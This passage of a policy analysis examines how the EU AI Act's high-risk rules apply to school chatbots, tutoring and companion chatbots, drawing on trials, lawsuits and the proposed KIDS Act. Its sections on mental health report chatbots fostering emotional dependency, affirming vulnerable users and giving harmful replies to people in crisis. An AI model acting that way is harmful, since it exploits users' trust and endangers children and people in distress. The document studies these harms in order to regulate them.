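BSA's request for examples is harder to dismiss. BSA wants the Commission to show when limits in contracts and product documents restrict high-risk uses "consistently". The whole test depends on that word, and the draft doesn't explain it. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry similarly asks for sample wording, positive and negative examples, a self-assessment template and a checklist of the minimum information that defines an intended purpose. The Commission could grant these requests without changing its position. A page of model clauses would help a small app company more than another paragraph of principle, and authorities could check a provider's terms against it.

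The Chamber also wants companies that document their systems openly and in good faith to be able to rely on their own classification, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation. This would protect a small firm that misread an unclear paragraph. It would also leave a school with an untested marking system if the provider had misclassified it by honest mistake, unless the authority could still require the provider to correct the classification. The Chamber's proposal that productivity tools under meaningful human oversight should generally not be high-risk conflicts more directly with the draft, because the Commission regards oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status.

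Civil-society groups also wanted changes from the Commission. According to CADE, CDT Europe wants the guidelines to say when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities. The software companies ask for something similar. CDT Europe also wants more attention to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output while formally making the decision themselves. A teacher might, for example, approve thirty suggested marks in five minutes. This concern supports the Commission's refusal to take a system off the high-risk list because a human reviews its output, whichever view of purpose one takes.

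Later, on 16 November, the AI Act Advisory Forum elected CDT Europe's deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, as one of its two co-chairs, Uuk reports. The other co-chair represents commercial views. The Commission has yet to adopt a final version of the guidelines, and it is unclear whether it will keep paragraph 12, add the examples that both BSA and the Chamber requested, or soften the rule on silence.

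The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will explain when a customer becomes the provider. If a chatbot sold for every purpose is already intended for marking, a school that uses it for marking has not changed its purpose and does not become the provider on that ground. If the Article 25 guidelines then treat the school as having changed the purpose, the two sets of guidelines will contradict each other.

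## The view that the list of high-risk uses misses harmful tutoring and companion chatbots

The declared-purpose view and paragraph 12 both start from the existing list of high-risk uses. Child-protection groups, consumer groups and some researchers think that list is too narrow. Annex III mostly covers systems that help someone make decisions about people, such as which students to admit or which patients to treat first. A tutoring chatbot that gives a pupil every answer doesn't do this, and neither does a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking late into the night. Any harm these chatbots do comes through the conversation, and clearer rules on intended purpose would not make them high-risk.

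The complaint is stronger for chatbots that only explain, answer questions and chat than for tutors that test pupils and adapt lessons to the results, because the entry on steering the learning process may already cover those tutors.

### Harm without a decision

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. A moderator reading any one of these messages would probably find nothing wrong with it. Over weeks or months, though, the child may come to rely on the companion at the expense of other people, without there being any single decision that someone could review or appeal.

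The fullest legal version of the argument is in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation BEUC produced with a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po. It focuses on chatbots marketed for companionship and emotional support, which it says stand apart because they remember what users disclose, mirror their moods, look or sound human, and are available at any hour. These features comfort people but can also make them dependent. BEUC concludes that the Act's risk classes "might not fully grasp systemic psychological harm" and wants stricter duties for the most immersive companions, whose social effects it compares to those of high-risk systems.

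Some psychiatrists describe a similar build-up in adults. BEUC quotes a 2025 preprint by Morrin and colleagues, who warn that long, affirming conversations may "reinforce epistemic instability, blur reality boundaries and disrupt self-regulation". That is, a person already losing touch with reality may get worse if the chatbot keeps agreeing with them.

Eurochild's *Children's Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a letter to two committees of the European Parliament, opposed any delay to the high-risk rules for systems "likely to interact with or impact children". More than 80 organisations and experts signed it, including Mental Health Europe. The letter did not ask for a new entry in Annex III, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the Annex III rules anyway. But while the Act's test is whether a system helps to judge children, the letter's wording suggests a test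 of whether children will talk to the system. That test would cover almost every popular chatbot, including one whose provider has banned every use listed in Annex III.

Sources also disagree about which chatbots count as companions. BEUC treats general assistants as a separate group because their makers do not encourage relationships from the outset. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, written for the US state's lawmakers, rejects the distinction as "not meaningful from a policy standpoint". It attributes the risks to the underlying language models and design features that therapy bots, tutors and products such as ChatGPT share.

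Because the Act is based on intended purpose, adding "companionship" to Annex III would cover an app sold as a virtual girlfriend but might not cover a general assistant that a teenager treats as a best friend. The assistant's maker could argue that it never offered the product for friendship. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the outcome of the same dispute about chatbots sold for every purpose.

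### What trials have found about learning

The best-known evidence of harm from chatbot tutoring comes from a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes, nearly a thousand students in all, to practise maths in one of three ways. Some had only their usual books and notes. Some also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor version, also running on GPT-4, that was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Teachers helped prepare its instructions.

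During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than students without one, and students with the tutor version scored 127 percent higher. Everyone then sat an exam without help. The students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without one. The tutor group did about as well as the students without a chatbot, so its gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

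The result supports the third view in one important respect, because some of these students learned less even though nobody used AI to grade or sort them. It also shows that the harm depended on how the chatbot behaved, since both groups used the same underlying model. It would be hard to separate the two chatbots with a list of purposes, because a provider would describe both as helping students practise maths.

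Other trials are more favourable. Kestin and colleagues, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), had nearly 200 physics students at Harvard University alternate between a class and a specially designed tutor built on GPT-4. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The trial covered two lessons with university students, so it provides little evidence on whether a twelve-year-old would still benefit after a year.

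*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. A human tutor checked each message from Google's model before the pupil saw it. Pupils tutored this way were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on the next topic than pupils who had only human tutors. Google was testing its own model, and the trial does not show what would have happened without the human check.

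These two tools were built for teaching, but a general chatbot can also be part of a successful programme. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school course in Nigeria in which pupils used Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. Pupils offered the course scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test than those who were not, a large effect for a school programme. However, the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the gain could have come partly from the additional teaching time.

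Together, the trials suggest that unsupervised use of an ordinary chatbot is the main worry, and that teachers or careful design can remove much of the harm. Models newer than those in the trials make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that may not help with the problem in Turkey, because a more accurate chatbot is even more useful to copy from.

### What is known about mental health

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Users' symptoms of depression fell by 51 percent on average, their symptoms of anxiety by 31 percent and their concerns about eating and weight by 19 percent.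 All three improved more among users than among people on the waiting list.

These results are encouraging, but a waiting list is an easy comparison. It cannot show whether Therabot works as well as a human therapist, or how much of the improvement came from having something supportive to do every day. The researchers had also spent years developing Therabot, which ran on models from 2023, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed at risk or the chatbot gave a bad reply. The trial is therefore good evidence for supervised therapy software, but it is weak evidence for the use that worries critics most, which is people turning to general chatbots without this supervision.

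*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, is one of the larger experiments on general chatbots. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But the researchers did not assign the amount of time, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used the chatbot more.

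Surveys show that many young people use chatbots in this way. BEUC cites a 2025 poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, in which 42 percent of teenagers reported the use of AI for mental-health support and the same share reported its use as a friend. Nearly one in five said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI. In a 2024 survey in Austria, 28 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds, and 41 percent of girls that age, used My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. These polls do not measure harm, and BEUC could find no public figures on how many people in the EU use the companions it examined.

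The most serious allegations are in American lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleges that the service lacked proper safeguards against sexual and suicidal conversations with teenagers. Other families have since brought similar claims, and several say their child became attached to a character and withdrew from friends and family.

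General chatbots have also led to lawsuits. The parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it through the same account. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that he misused the product. The case shows that a product's category may be a poor guide to its risks, and neither homework help nor confiding in a chatbot is clearly on the EU's high-risk list.

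BEUC also lists cases in which adults came to harm. A Belgian man died in 2023 after long conversations about climate change with a companion chatbot, and in 2025 a man in the United States with a history of mental instability, who had been talking to ChatGPT, committed a murder-suicide. These reports show that people in crisis confide in chatbots and that some replies may have made matters worse, but not how often this happens or how many people a chatbot has talked out of harming themselves.

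A rule against emotional dependency would not address incidents that have nothing to do with attachment. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026), a campaign group, points to a Finnish boy who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the stabbing of three female classmates in May 2025.

### The case against a longer list

Opponents of wider regulation can accept that some chatbots are dangerous and still doubt that adding uses to the high-risk list would help. The trials found benefits, at least for well-designed tools. Heavier duties might force a small maker of supervised therapy software out of the market, and people who would have used its software might turn to a general chatbot that nobody supervises.

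In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the Washington think tank ITIF argues for starting with parents, because good parental controls respect differences between families and between children far better than bans or sweeping restrictions on age or content. This approach is reasonable for a ten-year-old whose parents set up the account, but it offers less to a sixteen-year-old who hides the conversations and nothing to an adult.

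Opponents can also point to laws that already apply. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, confirms that the EU has no specific law on AI companions but notes that the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data-protection law may cover them. In May 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million for having no valid legal basis for processing users' data, an inadequate privacy policy and weak age checks. The fine did not depend on Replika being high-risk. But a company could fix all three faults and still sell an app that makes people dependent.

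The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit certain vulnerabilities, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. BEUC accepts that psychological harm can count, but objects to the word "significant", which it thinks permits manipulation up to the point where a user becomes addicted or dangerously dependent. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also covers only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. According to BEUC, this leaves out loneliness and grief, which are among the most common reasons for seeking a companion chatbot.

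BEUC's complaint that EU product-liability law leaves out psychological harm is less convincing, because the new Product Liability Directive expressly covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. The directive includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Families would still get no compensation for dependency that falls short of a diagnosis, and they would still have to show that the chatbot caused the damage.

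High-risk status may also be a poor fit for chatbot conversations. It requires human oversight, which makes sense for a marking system because a teacher can reread an essay before the mark counts. But nobody can review every message a chatbot sends a teenager without reading the teenager's private thoughts. People supervised the chatbots in the British tutoring trial and the Therabot trial, but those were small studies with willing participants. The duty to manage risks would be more useful because it would make providers look for harms such as dependency before release. The law could impose that duty without the rest of the high-risk rules.

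### Ways to extend the high-risk list

Under Article 7, the European Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Besides the limits on area and risk, the Commission must consider any harm the use has already caused, any documented allegations of harm, and whether the people affected are vulnerable, for example because of their age. The other factors include how much people benefit from the use and how well existing EU law already deals with the harm, both of which favour the opponents.

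Tutoring falls under education, which is already an area on the list, but it may not be as risky as the uses already listed. Wrongly failing an entrance exam may lose a pupil a place at university, while a pupil who relies on a chatbot for a term may do worse on one test and then catch up. Supporters of adding tutoring would have to show that it does lasting damage, or argue that lost learning affects the right to education. No trial described here followed pupils for long enough to show whether the damage lasts.

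For companion chatbots, by contrast, the alleged harm is grave enough, but no existing area clearly covers friendship. The area on essential services includes "enjoyment" of those services as well as access to them, so it arguably covers a therapy chatbot offered by a public health service. Only a very broad reading would also include a commercial companion app.

As adopted in 2024, Article 112 also requires the Commission to assess each year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need changing, and to report to Parliament and the Council. A broader evaluation, due by August 2028, covers whether the Act needs new areas of high-risk use, but neither review changes the law by itself.

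Uuk reports that small groups discussed AI companions or AI agents as possible topics for future advice at the AI Act Advisory Forum's meeting on 16 November 2026. The Forum, which brings outside groups and companies together to advise the Commission, is at a very early stage of considering the subject and cannot amend the Act.

CCDH would instead use the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. It wants the 2027 review of that law to add chatbots as a category and, in the meantime, the Commission to treat large standalone chatbots as very large search engines. Their providers would then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to minors, whatever purpose they had declared for their chatbots.

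### What the EU KIDS Act would change

The most concrete proposal would not change the high-risk list. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"), a draft regulation to protect minors online. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it is not yet binding.

The European Parliament's resolution *Protection of minors online* (2025), adopted in November, notes that minors are more vulnerable to AI companions and chatbots because their cognitive abilities are still developing, and that no EU law protects minors comprehensively across digital services. A month earlier, a parliamentary committee had backed a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent, according to MLex's *EU Parliament wants EU-wide age limit of 16 for social media* (2025).

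The Commission did not follow the committee on that point. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the proposal's age limits apply to social media and video-sharing services. Children could still use chatbots, but providers would have to design them differently. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

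Article 14 contains the main rules for chatbots. Roeingh explains that it imposes the same duties for AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. This avoids the argument over whether ChatGPT is a companion. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and they would have to assess the risks before release. All but the smallest companies would also have to monitor those risks afterwards. Social networks and games would not be allowed to switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

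These duties would apply by default unless the provider had established through an age check that the user was over 18. A provider might avoid high-risk status by banning grading in its terms, but it could not avoid these duties by writing "adults only" there, because they depend on whether minors can access the chatbot rather than on its stated purpose.

Deciding what counts as dependency will be hard. Roeingh points out that a child can return to the same chatbot and find comfort in it without obvious harm, and that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. A chatbot can also feel like a friend without calling itself one, because its developer trained it to be agreeable and warm. Article 14 does not expressly deal with training, so a provider could remove the hearts and pet names and leave the underlying behaviour much as it was.

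The rule on memory also has drawbacks. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Without that exception, a chatbot could miss a crisis because it could not use what a child had said about suicidal thoughts the night before. But the provider would have to keep enough of the conversation to know when the exception applied. The rule might also affect tutoring, since a general chatbot helping a pupil with algebra on Tuesday could not, by default, draw on Monday's session, in which the pupil had trouble with negative numbers. Roeingh finds the boundaries of both definitions hard to predict, so it is uncertain whether a product sold only to schools would count as a general conversational chatbot.

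Child-protection and AI-safety groups mostly welcome the proposal. Eurochild calls it "a necessary step". The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports putting companion chatbots and general chatbots under one set of rules. It says that existing law does not adequately address emotional dependency or harmful replies in a crisis. The institute also wants clearer definitions and independent verification of what providers do.

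The proposed KIDS Act would address only some of the harms that concern supporters of the third view. It covers attachment to chatbots, but nothing in Article 14, as Roeingh describes it, would stop a chatbot from doing a pupil's homework. It also would not protect adults, who feature in several of the reported deaths. The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, might help them. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also recognise that a grave misfortune can make a consumer vulnerable, which might cover some of the bereaved people whom BEUC thinks the AI Act leaves out.

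American states have moved faster, and they mostly regulate the service or the claims made about it instead of sorting systems by risk. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, although licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative work. The AI Act has no equivalent ban. Nevada forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental-health care. New York requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person, and California adopted similar rules in 2025. California went further on 10 September 2026 with a law known as Adam's Law. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law requires a chatbot's operator either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. The KIDS Act has a similar default.

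## Which uses of a chatbot in schools are high-risk

Point 3 of Annex III now lists four high-risk uses of AI in education: deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A chatbot used only to plan lessons falls under none of them.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, point 3 also covers early-childhood education, universities, vocational training and adult education, whether public or private, online or in person. But the system must mainly affect learners, so a chatbot for training teachers falls outside point 3, although it may fall under the separate entries on employment.

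Chatbots that a provider openly offers for one of these uses are the easier case, so this section starts with them. Whether a general-purpose chatbot is intended for these uses depends on how the dispute over paragraph 12 is resolved.

### Admission and assignment

A university can put a chatbot on its website to answer applicants' questions about entry requirements, the application process and available courses. The European Commission places this chatbot outside point 3(a) because it gives general information and makes no personal recommendation that could influence an admissions decision. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026), a presentation by a legal officer at the Commission's AI Office, uses the same example.

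A chatbot that reads applications and recommends whom to admit falls under point 3(a), even if it runs on the same model as one that answers questions about deadlines. Point 3(a) covers systems that assist with admission decisions as well as those that make them. An admissions officer may act on a recommendation to reject someone, but wouldn't use an answer about deadlines to decide an application.

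If the information chatbot wrongly tells an applicant that her vocational diploma does not meet the entry requirements, she may never apply and so lose her chance of a place. The chatbot probably still falls outside point 3(a), because the university has made no decision about her. The Commission also excludes a service that suggests degrees to school leavers based on their interests, because they still decide where to apply.

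Point 3(a) also covers assigning students to courses within an institution. The Commission's examples include systems that allocate children to public schools based on home address and available places, and systems that decide who is eligible for a scholarship. A chatbot that interviews families about their income and then decides who gets a bursary would therefore be high-risk.

### Marks that count and feedback that does not

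Point 3(b), on evaluating learning outcomes, is the most important entry for chatbots because it could cover both marking and tutoring. The European Commission describes this evaluation as appraising knowledge, skills and competences against standards such as curriculum goals. It distinguishes summative from formative assessment. Summative assessment leads to a grade or qualification, or comes at the end of a formal unit such as a term. Formative assessment happens during a course and is meant to help the student improve.

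Paragraph 223 of the draft limits point 3(b) to systems that contribute to a summative assessment. A chatbot that proposes a mark for coursework is therefore high-risk if the mark counts towards the final grade, but one that comments on unfinished coursework before the pupil hands it in is not, even if its comments are almost identical to those given with a mark.

Intermediate grades also count if they contribute to the final grade. A chatbot that marks a weekly quiz worth 2 percent of the year's grade is therefore high-risk, while one that marks a three-hour practice exam is probably not if the result doesn't count towards any grade. A school can apply this rule by checking which marks it records, though the rule can look arbitrary.

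*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) examines the use of language models to grade Estonia's national school-leaving essays. A system sold for that purpose would clearly fall under point 3(b), because the grade counts towards a qualification.

The Commission excludes formative tools from the high-risk category, such as tutoring systems that give personalised feedback, adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of the material, and analytics platforms that show teachers how students are progressing. It also excludes tools that students choose to use, such as a language-learning app, unless the tool leads to a certificate or other validation that public authorities recognise. A chatbot that a pupil chooses to use to practise algebra at home is therefore excluded, but if a chatbot's assessment of an adult's fluency earns her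 a recognised language certificate, its provider may have to meet the Act's high-risk obligations.

The Commission draws the distinction because of the effect on a student's life. A student can miss out on a university place or a job because of a wrong final grade, but can ignore a bad comment on a draft or ask the teacher about it. The University of the Basque Country (EHU) uses a similar test. Its guidance page, *AI and high-risk uses*, describes systems that assess learning as potentially sensitive when the outcome has "academic or administrative effects". This is slightly broader than a test based on grades, since a student could lose a grant over a poor progress report without any mark changing.

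### When feedback turns into a grade

The hardest example in the draft is a personalised learning assistant. It gives students feedback as they work and, at the end of each unit, produces a report with grades, strengths, weaknesses and recommendations. Most of this is formative, but the teacher also uses the reports to help decide grades at the end of the academic period, so the European Commission treats the assistant as high-risk.

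This result makes sense because if a chatbot's judgement in October influences a grade in June, it matters little to the student that the provider called it feedback. The example is harder to reconcile with the rule that classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, because a provider has to classify the assistant before selling it, when no teacher has yet used a report.

The example fits that rule if the provider intends teachers to use the reports for grading. Advertising them in a brochure as a way to make end-of-year grading easier would be enough to show this intent. If the provider instead describes the reports as revision aids, leaves out grades and tells schools not to base marks on them, there is a good case that the assistant is formative. If a teacher still uses the reports for grading, it is a separate question who then becomes the provider.

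Many products will fall between these cases. For example, a tutoring chatbot might give the teacher a score out of 100 for each pupil, with instructions that never mention grades. The teacher might use the scores to find out who needs help with fractions, but could also easily base end-of-term grades on them. Removing the scores would help the provider's case but not fully solve the problem, because a teacher can also base a grade on a sentence such as "has mastered quadratic equations".

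The same difficulty affects the analytics platforms that the Commission excludes. They give teachers "insights" into students' progress, and a teacher who has read all term that a pupil is struggling will probably remember it when grading. The final guidelines could clarify whether a provider must forbid using these insights for grading or only avoid encouraging it.

Combining a chatbot with other tools may also bring it under the high-risk rules. *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education* (2026) proposes a university platform with adaptive learning, chatbots, automated assessment and help with academic publishing, and concludes that the platform is likely to be high-risk. Under the draft, automated assessment would be enough to make it so if the marks count. A tutor or publishing assistant could stay outside the high-risk rules if it were genuinely separable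 and did not contribute to the marks, which gives universities a reason to keep such tools apart from their marking software.

### Whether the Act's wording covers adaptive tutoring

The Commission's draft distinguishes between summative and formative assessment, but Annex III does not. Point 3(b), as Eduverse reproduces it, covers the evaluation of learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". That seems to describe an adaptive tutor, which tests a pupil on fractions and, if she has not understood them, gives her more fractions before moving on to percentages.

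In paragraph 221, the European Commission lists the purposes an evaluation may serve, including recommending remedial modules and adaptive learning resources as well as grades and certificates. Yet paragraph 224 excludes adaptive learning systems that adjust the difficulty of course materials to a student's performance.

The two paragraphs can be read consistently. Paragraph 222 says that a summative assessment can itself steer a student's learning. For example, a poor result in an end-of-year maths exam might put a pupil in a remedial class. On this reading, the words about steering confirm that an exam counts even if the school uses the result to choose the pupil's next class instead of issuing a certificate. They do not extend point 3(b) to every quiz inside a tutoring program.

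The term "learning outcomes" gives this reading some support. The European Qualifications Framework, the EU's system for comparing qualifications, defines it as what a learner knows and can do on completing a learning process, which suggests an assessment at the end of that process. But a unit on fractions is also a learning process, and a tutor may well test whether the pupil has completed it.

The purpose of the entry also supports the Commission's position. The entry lists education uses because they may affect the course of a person's education and career, and choosing the next algebra exercise rarely does. Recital 56, which explains the entry, opens by calling AI in education important for promoting high-quality digital education (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 56*). It would be odd for legislators to say this and then classify almost every adaptive tutor as high-risk.

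The wording of point 3(b) is an obstacle to the Commission's blanket exclusion of adaptive systems. "Including when" normally makes clear that a category covers what follows. In paragraph 223, the Commission derives its limit from the words "evaluate learning outcomes" without discussing the phrase about steering that comes after them in the Act. The paragraph also requires an evaluation "towards a final decision", a condition that point 3(b) does not contain. A court could accept that a single exercise is too trivial to count and still reject the blanket exclusion.

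According to CADE, CDT Europe wants the Commission to treat formative assessment by AI as high-risk on the same terms as summative assessment, because it can significantly influence students' learning outcomes. The argument is plausible, since an AI tutor that wrongly rates a pupil as weak at maths and gives her easy work for a year could do more harm than one wrong mark. The Turkish trial also showed that a chatbot can harm learning without grading anyone. But CDT Europe's position would also cover the pronunciation app, which does not seem to need the same rules as the maths tutor.

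Some developers had already assumed the broader reading. *Future-Proofing Programmers* (2025) describes CoTutor, a system that adapts its feedback and teaching strategies to a programming student's progress. Its developers classed it as high-risk even though they did not design it to grade students. They cited point 3(d), which covers cheating in tests, so they probably did not rely on a close reading of the Annex. Still, their conclusion shows how a careful developer could have understood the Act before the Commission published its draft. Under paragraph 224, CoTutor would probably not be high-risk.

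### Deciding what level a student should study

Point 3(c) covers systems that assess the level of education a person will receive or be able to access. A language school might have a chatbot talk to each new student for ten minutes and tell staff whether the student belongs in the beginner, intermediate or advanced class. The European Commission treats such placement tools as high-risk. A chatbot that helps a student think about which courses to apply for, based on her interests and career goals, falls outside point 3(c) because it advises the student rather than the institution.

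The entry also makes it less certain that adaptive tutoring is excluded. Under paragraph 224, an adaptive system that changes the difficulty of the material is not high-risk, but under paragraph 227, point 3(c) can cover a system that uses a student's current knowledge to determine the most suitable "course, programme, or training module" to follow next. A chatbot that moves a pupil from the basic algebra module to the advanced one arguably both changes the difficulty and determines the next module.

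The most workable test is whether the chatbot changes what the school lets a pupil study. A chatbot that only varies the exercises while the whole class covers the same syllabus is adjusting difficulty, but one whose assessment keeps some pupils out of the advanced module for the rest of the year is deciding their level. The Commission does not use this test, and cases involving short modules that pupils can repeat at any time would still be unclear.

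Support for pupils with special educational needs raises the same problem. The Commission excludes a learning companion from point 3(b) if it reads text aloud to a dyslexic pupil, enlarges the font and adjusts the pace. But it gives recommending extra reading help for a dyslexic student as an example of what point 3(c) systems do. A provider would be safer if the companion changed only how it presents the material and staff decided who gets extra support.

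### Cheating in tests

Point 3(d) covers a system only if it both monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour during a test that counts towards a grade. A chatbot built into an online exam platform would be covered if it tracked what students did on screen and alerted the invigilator to possible cheating. If it also tried to infer guilt or nervousness from their faces, it could breach the Act's ban on emotion recognition in education.

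A chatbot that checks homework for plagiarism falls outside point 3(d). The European Commission explains that students do homework unsupervised and that the check happens after they submit it, with no live monitoring. A lack of live monitoring is not enough on its own to exclude a system, however, because the Commission also says that monitoring can be asynchronous. A system that reviews recordings of an exam the next day would therefore still be covered.

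This leaves a gap. If a chatbot wrongly flags a pupil's final coursework as AI-written, she may fail the course, just as she may if a monitoring system wrongly flags her for cheating in an exam. One could argue that a plagiarism checker falls under point 3(b) instead if its result helps determine a mark that counts. The Commission discusses plagiarism only under point 3(d), so the question remains open.

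### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system that matches one of the four uses may still avoid high-risk status under the exemption in Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter. It has to meet only one of four conditions, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

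The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. A chatbot that sorts applications by the school year they are for would meet it, but one that sorts them into "promising" and "weak" would not, because it makes a value judgement about the applicants. The Commission also exempts a tool that calculates a final grade as the weighted average of existing marks.

A system can also qualify if it improves the result of work that a human has already completed. For example, a chatbot could tell a teacher that an exam question is ambiguous, or tidy up the language of written feedback. A chatbot that re-marks an essay and proposes 14 points instead of 11 would not qualify, because an improvement must not change the outcome or the student's position.

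Another condition covers systems that look for patterns in past decisions. A chatbot might flag that a teacher who usually marks generously has given low marks to several similar essays. A person must then properly review the discrepancy before anyone changes a mark. In a recruitment example, the Commission says that evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics is profiling, which rules out the exemption. A system that assessed what each teacher is like as a marker could fail to qualify for the same reason.

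Finally, a system can do preparatory work for an assessment without being high-risk, as long as it supplies only general input. A chatbot that suggests questions for finding out whether a student is ready for a course is preparing the assessment, but if it reads her answers and recommends a level, it is carrying out the assessment. This reasoning would probably also exempt a chatbot sold only for writing exam questions and model answers before lecturers grade by hand, which is close to the case that worried Schnurr. The e-Assessment Association's *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, a response to the consultation, likewise argues that AI in assessment "is not a single use case" and mentions drafting questions among its uses.

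A provider that relies on the exemption must register the system and record its intended purpose, which listed use it falls under, which condition it meets and why it does not perform profiling. The Commission encourages deployers to check the EU database before buying, so a school could look up whether a provider has relied on the exemption.

Oddly, providers have to document and register a tool that proofreads exam papers, but not an AI tutor that records every mistake a child makes. This is because the Commission treats the proofreading tool as a listed use that qualifies for the exemption, while the tutor is not a listed use under paragraph 224.

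One of the Commission's examples is also hard to reconcile with its own conditions for exemption. An invigilator suspects a student of cheating in an online test and asks an AI system to confirm or reject the suspicion. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts the system because it improves a completed human activity. But the invigilator has only a suspicion at that point, the report could lead to a sanction, and judging a student from behaviour patterns looks like profiling. A provider would be unwise to rely on this example until the Commission adopts or revises it.

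### Why profiling matters only for listed uses

An AI system's processing is always automated, so it profiles a person if it uses personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their performance, interests or behaviour. Simply grouping pupils by age is not necessarily profiling. A chatbot that records a pupil's errors and predicts which topics she will find difficult is almost certainly profiling her.

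Profiling does not by itself make a chatbot high-risk. The rule in Article 6(3) applies to "an AI system referred to in Annex III", so a provider first has to check whether the chatbot falls under a listed use. If it does not, profiling does not affect its class under the education entries, though data-protection law may still restrict the profiling. If the chatbot does fall under a listed use and profiles people, the provider cannot rely on any of the exemption's four conditions.

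In paragraph 215 of the draft, the European Commission says that education systems which perform profiling should always be high-risk, but this refers only to systems that already fall under one of the four uses. In *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*, a 2025 submission that concentrated on point 3, AI Accountability Lab had asked the Commission to clarify undefined terms and the Act's interaction with data-protection law.

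The rule on profiling makes the dispute over point 3(b) matter more for adaptive tutoring. If the Commission is right that tutoring is not a listed use, a tutoring system can build a detailed profile of each pupil without triggering any high-risk duties. If CDT Europe's broader position prevails, the same profile disqualifies the system from the exemption, however low the stakes are. Either way, there is no middle category of adaptive tutoring systems that providers must document and register but need not treat as high-risk. The Commission may have excluded formative tools so broadly partly because the exemption could not have covered most of them.

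### Why a teacher's final say is not enough

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, a system stays on the high-risk list even if the teacher always makes the final decision, as many providers promise, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Paragraph 71 adds that a provider cannot avoid high-risk status simply by requiring a human to take part.

In its discussion of placement tools, the European Commission reasons that a badly designed system could misclassify students and harm their opportunities, even if teachers can override its recommendations about a student's level. A teacher may not have time to reassess thirty pupils, or may trust the chatbot more than their own impression of a quiet child.

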